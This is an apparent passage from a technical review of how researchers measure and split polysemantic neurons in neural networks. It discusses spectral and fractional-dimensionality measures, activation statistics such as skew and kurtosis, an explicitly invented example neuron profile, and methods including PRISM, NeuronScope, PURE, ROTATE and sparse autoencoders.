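The spectral measure also explains what fractional dimensionality averages away. The denominator of that score is the sum of a feature's squared dot products with all features, including itself, and this sum equals *W*ᵢᵀ*FW*ᵢ. If we split *W*ᵢ into its parts in the different eigenspaces, *F* multiplies each part by its eigenvalue λₑ. Writing *p*ₑ for the share of squared length in eigenspace *e*, we get

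*W*ᵢᵀ*FW*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² × Σₑ *p*ₑλₑ

The sum on the right is the mean eigenvalue, weighted by the feature's shares. Since the numerator of fractional dimensionality is |*W*ᵢ|⁴,

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² ÷ (mean eigenvalue)

Rock therefore has a *D* of 1/1.5 = 2/3, and heads has a *D* of 1/2. But a feature of length 1 that lies half in an eigenspace with eigenvalue 1 and half in one with eigenvalue 3 also has a mean eigenvalue of 2, so its *D* is 1/2 too.

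Four features in a plane are enough to produce such a case: (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The eigenvalue is 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first direction is much more crowded, and the feature at (0.71, 0.71) is split equally between them. The alternative capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, which reflects the best possible linear reading, multiplies the squared length by the mean of 1/λ, whereas *D* divides it by the mean of λ. This capacity is (1/3 + 1)/2, or 0.67, for the split feature but only 0.5 for heads, so a linear method can recover more of the split feature even though *D* is the same for both.

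The spectral measure still leaves out how features are arranged within an eigenspace. Four features in a plane might form two opposite pairs at right angles, or they might lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both arrangements have an eigenvalue of 2 everywhere in the plane, so every feature has the same spectral measure. But the first contains exact opposites, which have a cosine of −1, while the largest absolute cosine between different features in the second is 0.71.

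The spectral measure can also merge unrelated groups of features. Suppose the layer had two more dimensions and stored the three colours of a traffic light as a triangle in them. *F* would have an eigenvalue of 1.5 on that plane too, so all six features would lie in a single four-dimensional eigenspace, and the measure could not separate hand games from traffic lights.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the theory on 3,200 toy networks that stored 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions. The fractional dimensionalities in each network added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, the maximum possible. They prove that when the sum reaches this limit, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. Each feature's spectral measure is then a single eigenvalue, which follows from the feature's length and *D*. The spectral measure adds information when features spread over several eigenspaces, and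 in these networks that happened mainly to a few features when features were very rare. Whether features in real language models spread out this way is still unknown, because the experiments confirmed the limit only in toy models.

### From features to a neuron

Both methods describe features or pairs of features, so neither directly measures how many things a neuron responds to. To apply them to a neuron, a researcher needs to estimate the feature directions in that neuron's layer. Many SAEs, including those of Costa and Tolooshams, are trained on the residual stream (the running total passed from one layer of a language model to the next), whose coordinates are not neurons.

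An SAE trained on the neurons' activations lets a researcher divide effective interference exactly among neurons, because the overlap of two feature directions is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of their entries for that neuron. Suppose two features have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer with two neurons, and the mean product of their activations over all inputs is 0.05. The first neuron contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to their effective interference and the second contributes −0.025. The total is 0 because the directions are at right angles, but both neurons mix the two features, so a researcher interested in neurons should keep the separate contributions.

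For the spectral measure, one can calculate the share of a neuron's axis that lies in each eigenspace. In the games example, the third neuron's axis lies wholly in the coin eigenspace. If a rotation mixed the second and third axes by 45 degrees, each of those neurons would lie half in the hand-game plane and half on the coin axis. These shares would show that each neuron takes part in two groups of features, but not which features in each group activate it.

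### Statistics of activations and weights

Other profiles start from neurons and need no dictionary. In an influential example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five copies of each of two GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, to find neurons with a close counterpart in the other copies. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that copy's layers. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other copies, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

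To see what distinguishes these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues calculated eight statistics for each neuron. Four describe its activations over 100 million tokens: how often they are positive, and the mean, skew and kurtosis of the values before the activation function. The other four describe its weights: the constant added to its input, the total squared length of its incoming and outgoing weights, the cosine between the two, and the kurtosis of its effects on the vocabulary. They reported each statistic as a percentile within the neuron's layer so that layers with different scales can be compared.

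Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from rare extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons were close to these values. Universal neurons usually had high skew and high kurtosis. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific feature.

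But skew and kurtosis do not measure how many features a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its skew is 9.8 and its kurtosis is 98, whether that 1% is all lipstick or half lipstick and half wild boars. A neuron with the same two values that detects a single feature present in half of all inputs has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 1. High kurtosis is therefore evidence that whatever activates the neuron is rare, and a neuron with low kurtosis may still be monosemantic.

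Skew and kurtosis aren't independent evidence either. Kurtosis is always at least 1 plus the square of the skew, so a neuron with a skew of 9.8 must have a kurtosis of at least 97. Other statistics are related empirically. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with very frequent activations almost always had incoming and outgoing weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, but could not fully explain why.

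### Combinations that one statistic would miss

The profile is more useful for studying what a neuron does to the output. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the model's final weight matrix estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. One neuron in the medium-sized model raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and hardly affects other tokens. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Both have high kurtosis because their effects are concentrated on a few tokens.

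Skew distinguishes neurons that raise the scores of a small set of tokens from neurons that lower them. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that adds 1 to the scores of 350 tokens has a kurtosis of 141 and a skew of 11.8, while a neuron that subtracts 1 from the same scores has the same kurtosis and a skew of −11.8. Gurnee and colleagues found that high-kurtosis neurons with positive skew become more common after about the middle of the network and that those with negative skew outnumber them in the last layers, a change that kurtosis alone would not have shown.

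Neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who looked only at their activations might therefore conclude that they predict years, which is the opposite of their direct effect.

In another case, two statistics seemed to conflict. One neuron in the last layer had the 15th-largest weights in the medium-sized model, which suggests that it matters, since training penalises large weights. Yet its direct effects on token scores varied less than those of any other neuron, which suggests that it does nothing. A normalisation step just before the output explains both results, because it divides the activations by their overall spread. The neuron increases this spread by adding a large value in a direction that the final weights almost ignore. The normalisation then shrinks all the scores, which makes the model less certain about the next token. Gurnee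 and colleagues confirmed this by fixing the neuron's activation at larger values, although in some cases a higher activation made the model more certain. Most of the other neurons with very large weights were less interesting and were active mainly at the start of a text.

Later work has used the same statistics for different purposes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also uses the sign of the skew to tell whether a neuron promotes or suppresses tokens, but subtracts 3 from kurtosis so that a normal distribution scores 0. A kurtosis of 3 therefore indicates much heavier tails than a normal distribution, whereas in the earlier paper it is the normal distribution's own score. *CRANE* (2026) calculates the kurtosis of a neuron's estimated relevance to each language and selects the neurons above a threshold. It uses a single number to produce a list of neurons to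 intervene on, and describes the threshold as a way to control the length of that list, not as a definition of a language-specific neuron.

Averaging skew and kurtosis over many neurons can hide differences between them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a skew of 0.0014 and a kurtosis of 3.7 for GPT-2 on a dataset of film reviews. Positive and negative skews can cancel across neurons, so a value near 0 for the whole model does not mean that each neuron's activations are symmetrical.

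### How stable these statistics are

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training in five small GPT-2 models. The share of universal neurons depended much more on the cutoff for excess correlation than on the stage of training:

| Cutoff | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
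| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

A profile should give the correlation instead of the label "universal". Over 80% of the neurons that passed the middle cutoff at one checkpoint also passed it at a later one, and over 90% did in the last two layers.

Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others, about 95% of the total, had very little effect. This would mean that the model hardly needs most of its neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication, preferably with groups of the same size.

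A neuron's role in a particular behaviour can change during training even if the neuron keeps its counterpart in other models. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) followed the neurons for one programming construct, checking every 1,000 training steps, and found that the neurons that carry the behaviour kept changing after the behaviour itself had settled. This is compatible with the finding on the persistence of matched neurons, which is a different measurement. The paper also cites a study of the language model OLMo-7B that looked for the neurons behind 906 facts. The top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. A profile that includes a neuron's effect on a behaviour should therefore name the checkpoint.

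### A profile for one neuron

The table gives an example profile of an invented neuron in a language model, based on a million tokens of text. The neuron responds mainly to dates and chess notation. All the numbers are invented, but a researcher could obtain each of them with the methods described so far.

| Property | Measure | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Share of tokens with a positive activation | 2% | Depends on the text, for example on how much of it is about chess |
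| Number | Effective number of SAE latents that drive the neuron, order 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 4.0 across three SAE seeds |
| Evenness | Shares of the total response | Dates 60%, chess 30%, ten others 1% each | 52% to 66% for dates across the seeds |
| Relatedness | Similarity of the descriptions of dates and chess | 0.15 | 0.32 with a second text encoder; random pairs score 0.14 and 0.31 |
| Overlap | Cosine between the two directions | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 across the seeds |
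| Co-occurrence | Tokens on which both latents are active | 40 | 29 to 54, if tokens are independent |
| Effect | Rise in prediction error when the average replaces the activation | Dates 0.03, chess 0.00 | 0.01 either way for each |
| Reproducibility | Excess correlation with neurons in other models | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 across four models |

The shares show two main features and a weak tail, although the effective number of 3.1 could be read as three features. Whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on the definition. It responds to two unrelated features, so it meets Elhage and colleagues' definition. But it fails the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues, because changing its activation has no measurable effect on predictions about chess. A single score would have to favour one of these answers without showing that the answer depends on the definition.

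The uncertainty column also prevents some mistakes. The relatedness score more than doubles with the second encoder, but under both encoders the two descriptions are about as similar as random ones.

The co-occurrence line is less certain than its interval suggests, because the 40 shared tokens may all come from a few records of dated chess games. If the date latent is active on 0.8% of tokens and the chess latent on 0.3%, independence predicts 24 shared tokens, and those few documents could account for the excess. A researcher should resample whole documents instead of tokens, which would probably widen the interval.

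Only the effect line of the profile comes from an intervention. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring what happens, so the other lines cannot support them, even if they all agree.

### What profiles cost

Profiles need more data than single scores, particularly for rare events. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If 40 latents are active at a time and all are used equally often, a given pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. Costa and Tolooshams used two million tokens for evaluation, which would give about 12 co-occurrences per pair. An estimate from 12 events has a typical error of almost 30%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 17 million tokens. Pairs that co-occur less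 often than average need even more. If a pair never co-occurs in two million tokens, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 in a million.

Measuring reproducibility requires several trained models. Nobody is likely to train five copies of a large language model just to find out which neurons recur.

A profile also doesn't give a single ranking of neurons. One neuron is clearly cleaner than another only if it is at least as good on every line. If a profile has six independent lines, this is true of only one pair of neurons in 32. For all other pairs, the researcher has to decide how much each line matters, and combining the lines with those weights gives a single score again. The advantage is that readers can see the weights and change them.

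Separate numbers are no more valid than the methods that produce them. If a profile listed the Polysemanticity Index's cluster separation on its own line, the faulty baseline would still make that line meaningless. Several lines can also be wrong for the same reason. In the sample profile, the number of features, their shares, their overlap and their co-occurrence all depend on the same SAEs. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained their SAEs from other seeds, the totals for the whole dictionary followed a similar course. But only 31% of the latents in TopK SAEs, a common type, had a close match (a cosine above 0.7) in the dictionary from another seed, and only 16% did in another type. If matches are independent, both latents in a TopK pair have one only about 10% of the time. A profile of a particular pair may therefore describe one training run more than the network.

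Finally, reporting more numbers gives a researcher more chances to find a favourable one. If a new training method has no real effect and the researcher tests eight independent lines at the usual 5% level, there is about a 34% chance that at least one appears to improve. Choosing among cutoffs, encoders and orders of the effective number raises that chance further. The researcher can limit this problem by choosing the lines, the settings and the expected direction of each change before measuring anything, and by reporting every line, including those that did not change.

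## Splitting a neuron's behaviour into parts

A profile treats the neuron as one unit. Researchers can also divide a neuron's behaviour into parts and describe each part. The lipstick-and-boar neuron, for example, would have one part that responds to lipstick and another that responds to boars. Depending on the method, researchers look for these parts in the inputs that activate the neuron, in the earlier neurons that drive it, or in its weights. A more radical approach replaces neurons with SAE latents as the unit of analysis.

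### Five descriptions instead of one

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* derives its similarity score from five descriptions of each neuron. These descriptions are useful even without the score. For example, OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

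The table gives their AUROC on the same test as before, using newly written texts, with ten texts per description and 1,000 control texts. The last column is for an existing method that writes one description per neuron or latent.

| | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
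| SAE latents in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE latents in Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of the five descriptions scores clearly higher than the single description, but the average of the five does not. Picking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are useless. With ten texts per description, the AUROC of a useless description typically varies by about 0.09 around 0.5, so the best of five would average about 0.61. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons the descriptions of other neurons, the best of five reached 0.65, about the same as the single description.

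PRISM usually finds at least one description that fits a GPT-2 XL neuron, since 0.85 is well above 0.65. The evidence that these neurons have several meanings is weaker. If the best description averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average only 0.60, compared with 0.49 for descriptions taken from other neurons. Showing that a neuron is polysemantic would require descriptions of at least two unrelated concepts that each score above the controls. Ten texts per description are too few to establish that for most neurons.

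PRISM is also slow. It takes about nine minutes per neuron on one GPU, so describing all the neurons in GPT-2 XL would take more than five years at that rate.

### Splitting explanations and rewriting them

*NeuronScope* calls its clustering activation-based, but the algorithm groups sentences about the neuron and not the texts that activate it. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate the neuron most and writes broad explanations.
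2. GPT-4o splits these into single statements of the form "This neuron activates when…".
3. A clustering algorithm groups the statements by their embeddings, and the statement closest to the centre of each group represents it.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative statement in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one with the highest score.

The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations on held-out text and the activations another model predicts from the explanation. The study covered 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B.

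This comparison does not show that several explanations are better than one. The baseline is the same method without step 4, so it splits each neuron in the same way. *NeuronScope* compares its explanations with single descriptions for only five neurons, side by side and without scores. Part of the gain may come from selection, because step 4 keeps the best of up to 40 candidates according to the same score used to measure the gain.

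The paper's worked example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, shows how much the parts depend on the language model's wording. GPT-4o wrote three explanations, which concerned words such as "Calculate", the start of a line of code or comment, and faulty code. It split them into 16 statements, which ended up as six final explanations:

- isolated symbols such as "#", or empty double braces
- plus signs that mark added lines in a comparison of two versions of a file
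- a "#" that starts a Python comment
- code with errors
- unfinished code
- the first character of a comment line

The six explanations are poor evidence that the neuron has six meanings. None of them mentions words about calculation, although two of the 16 statements did. Three could describe the same "#" at the start of a Python comment. The double braces may not come from the original texts, because the pipeline apparently uses them to mark activating tokens in the excerpts that GPT-4o reads.

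### Splitting by the neurons that drive it

Two inputs can activate a neuron equally but through different earlier neurons. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this difference in *PURE* to split neurons in image classifiers, including the lipstick-and-boar neuron. They assumed that each feature of a neuron has its own circuit, a set of earlier neurons that together produce the activation.

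PURE starts with the 100 images that activate a neuron most. For each image, it calculates how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, by multiplying the lower neuron's activation by the effect that a small change in that activation has on the upper neuron. If the upper neuron is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, these contributions are the same products that Foote used as an embedding. *K*-means then groups the 100 lists of contributions, one per image, usually into two clusters, and each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". PURE assigns a new image to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to the image's own.

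In the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, PURE separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard in another. To evaluate the splits, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered for the neuron and compared CLIP embeddings within and between clusters. PURE's clusters were better separated than those from an earlier method that uses the activations of the neuron's whole layer, which reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, those activations also differ between pictures with boats and those with aeroplanes.

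Two is often the wrong number of clusters. At least two neurons in ResNet-50 seem to have three meanings, which two clusters cannot separate properly. Clustering made a larger difference for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons, which suggests that most are fairly monosemantic, but *k*-means splits those in two as well.

CLIP is also a questionable way to evaluate these splits. One neuron appears to respond to a triangular shape that occurs in both dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so a method that kept them together would score worse even though it described the neuron correctly. Dreyer and colleagues point this out. A more direct test would disable the lower neurons that drive one part and check that the neuron still responds to the other, but they did not do this.

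### Splitting the weights

In recent language models, the easiest way to split a neuron's behaviour is by the sign of its activation, which requires no clustering. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through an activation function, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two cases correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions, so Piotrowski counts each neuron as two units. PRISM describes only positive activations, so it may miss half of the behaviour of Llama neurons.

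*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, from April 2026, presents ROTATE, a method that finds a neuron's parts without running text through the model. ROTATE projects the neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, as Gurnee and colleagues did, to get one number per token, and searches for directions in which these numbers have high kurtosis (the average fourth power of the standardised numbers, minus 3).

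A small example shows why maximising kurtosis can separate concepts. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a weight vector gives 100 tokens about lipstick and 100 about boars a value of 1, and the rest a value of 0. Its kurtosis is 495. A vector for the lipstick tokens alone would have a kurtosis of 995, so a search for higher kurtosis moves towards one of the two concepts.

But a search that only maximised kurtosis could go past a concept to a single token, whose vector would have a kurtosis of almost 100,000. ROTATE therefore rotates the weight vector towards higher kurtosis while penalising distance from the original direction. After finding one direction, or "channel", it masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again. The researchers ran 50 rounds for each weight vector.

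The test covered the channels of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71% of the channels passed, compared with 34 to 49% for the best results from parts taken from existing SAEs. Random channels passed 17 to 25% of the time, well above the 5% expected from the significance level, so the test is fairly lenient.

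The more interesting evidence comes from interventions. If *w* is the weight vector and *v* is a channel with length 1, the researchers removed the channel by replacing *w* with

*w* − (*w* · *v*)*v*

They took the 1,000 inputs that activated each neuron most and assigned each input *x* to the channel with the largest *v* · *x*. Removing that channel reduced the neuron's activation on the input almost to zero, while removing a different channel hardly changed it.

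The test itself produces some of this contrast. Removing a channel subtracts (*w* · *v*)(*v* · *x*) from the weighted sum, so if all the channels have similar angles to *w*, removing the assigned channel subtracts the most. This does not explain why the activation falls almost to zero. Repeating the test with random directions at the same angles to *w* would show how much of the effect is specific to these channels.

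The researchers also tested the outgoing weights by inserting the weight vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and recording the output. Removing a channel made its tokens 87 to 90% less frequent. Removing another channel of the same neuron made them 14 to 24% more frequent on average, with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so the channels are less independent than the averages suggest. This test decodes the weight vector outside its normal context and does not measure how the channel affects ordinary text.

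ROTATE has an advantage at moderate activations because it does not start from a neuron's strongest inputs. The researchers combined each neuron's channel descriptions into a single longer description, and a language model judged which of two descriptions better explained an activation. For inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the model chose ROTATE's description over one from a strong method based on top inputs in 63 to 69% of comparisons. For the top 100 inputs, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that also lists the tokens most closely aligned with the neuron's weights.

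### Using SAE latents instead of neurons

An SAE splits a whole layer at once, so it can find features that several neurons share. Piotrowski gives an example from Gemma 3 4B. When the model had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, but none was specific to red. The matching transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Splitting each of the three neurons separately would have produced three fragments of the same feature.

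Latents are particularly useful for specific features. Piotrowski looked for the best neuron and the best transcoder latent for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The latent's top-activating text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Latents are also easier to tell apart at moderate activations. In a test of how well a judge can distinguish the examples that activate two different units, neurons did about as well as latents on their strongest examples, but clearly worse on examples from the full range of activations.

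Latents are not necessarily monosemantic. Some blend several senses of a word, and latents that copy neurons may retain some of the neurons' mixed behaviour, although they are active only about a third as often as the originals. Many latents also do not reappear when training starts from another random seed.

In one type of transcoder, the final directions of the latents that do not copy a neuron also depend partly on chance, with a median cosine of 0.48 to their random starting directions. These latents reproduce little of the original layer's local behaviour. Piotrowski calculated how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input, and compared these responses using cosine similarity. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron copies alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other latents.

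Scores for latents need testing too, because a high AUROC does not show that a neuron or latent represents a particular phrase. In the experiment with phrases, the best neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988 for distinguishing texts that contained a phrase from texts that didn't, yet almost none had the phrase in the text that activated them most. A neuron that responds to a broader topic could presumably score this high if the texts without the phrase are about something else.

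### Tracing circuits with neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, challenges the view that neurons are too mixed to help researchers trace how a language model produces an answer. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The researchers looked for a small set of units that preserved this choice when they replaced the activations of all other units with their averages. They also checked that the model lost its preference when they replaced the set's activations instead.

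A circuit of about 200 neurons met both criteria almost perfectly, as did a circuit of the same number of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. Many used the outputs of an MLP layer, which mix all its neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. The usual method for estimating each unit's contribution is also noisy, and a newer method closed the remaining gap.

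The researchers then traced how a version of the same model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top prediction.

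The neurons in this circuit are not all monosemantic. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is associated with words that end in "un". So a neuron can be useful in a circuit even if it has other roles, because the rest of its group narrows down what it contributes. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the example does not show that the other 234 are equally easy to understand.

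Piotrowski's results also support neurons as a starting point. A model that kept only the most active neurons at each token, with a trained linear correction, matched the original model's predictions more closely than one that used transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. The transcoders may therefore have used some of their capacity for details that hardly affect predictions. These experiments used models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

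### Do the methods find the same parts?

No published study seems to have applied all these methods to the same neurons. They also separate different things and set the number of parts in different ways:

| Method | What it separates | Number of parts | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Texts that activate the neuron | Five, chosen in advance | Whether new texts activate the neuron |
| NeuronScope | Statements about the neuron | 2.2 to 5.5 on average, set by the clustering | Whether explanations predict activations |
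| PURE | Contributions of earlier neurons | Usually two, chosen in advance | Visual similarity within and between parts |
| ROTATE | Directions in the neuron's weights | 50 rounds per weight vector, chosen in advance | Removal of parts from the weights |
| SAE | Activations of a whole layer | Depends on dictionary size and training | Reconstruction, and scores for each latent |

Only NeuronScope determines the number of parts from the data, and its result still depends on how many statements GPT-4o writes. Each group needs at least two statements, so the 16 statements about neuron 8893 could form at most eight groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM would give five parts per neuron, NeuronScope about five, and ROTATE up to 50 per weight vector, but none of these numbers is a reliable count of a neuron's features.

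Limited evidence suggests that different methods may not split a neuron's behaviour the same way. Piotrowski found that a neuron's activations form coherent clusters, but could not connect these clusters to the latents that transcoders learn. In PURE's experiments, images of one insect class formed their own cluster because their contributions were so similar, while CLIP grouped the same neuron's images differently. Researchers could test agreement directly by sorting the same 1,000 inputs with two methods and measuring how often both put the same pairs together, corrected for chance.

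The parts of a neuron's input need not match the parts of its output. A neuron passes on only one number, which scales the same outgoing weights whatever caused the activation. The inputs of the lipstick-and-boar neuron fall into two groups, but an image from either group produces all the neuron's effects together, in the same mixture.

### Graded and combined responses

Clustering works best for neurons with several distinct meanings. Some neurons respond to a quantity that varies along a scale. Piotrowski describes neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activation peaks a certain number of characters into a line of text. A method that groups texts by topic could give such a neuron five unrelated descriptions, even though the neuron has a single role. Tight clusters would not rule out this error, since *k*-means also divides inputs that are spread evenly along a scale.

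*NeuronScope* includes a possible case of this kind. Its three explanations for one neuron are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of any towns. These categories are nested, and the neuron may simply respond more strongly the closer a name is to the examples that activate it most.

Clustering can also misrepresent a neuron that combines properties. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for red objects and 1 for round ones, and its inputs include equal numbers of objects that are only red, only round, or both. The lists of contributions for these three groups are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With three clusters, PURE would find three parts, although the neuron only adds two properties. With two, *k*-means would arbitrarily put the red round objects with one of the other groups. Splitting the weights could find the two properties, but would not show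 how the neuron combines them.

Splitting a neuron's behaviour into parts is harder in recent language models because they compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two values, each with its own set of incoming weights. To describe a whole neuron, ROTATE uses 25 channels from each set. This gives 625 possible pairs, and listing the channels separately does not show which pairs matter.

A researcher can test how a neuron combines two properties by constructing inputs that have only the first, only the second, and both. If the neuron's activations are 1, 1 and 2, it adds their effects. If they are 0, 0 and 1, it responds only to the combination. If they are 1, 1 and 1, either property is enough to activate it.
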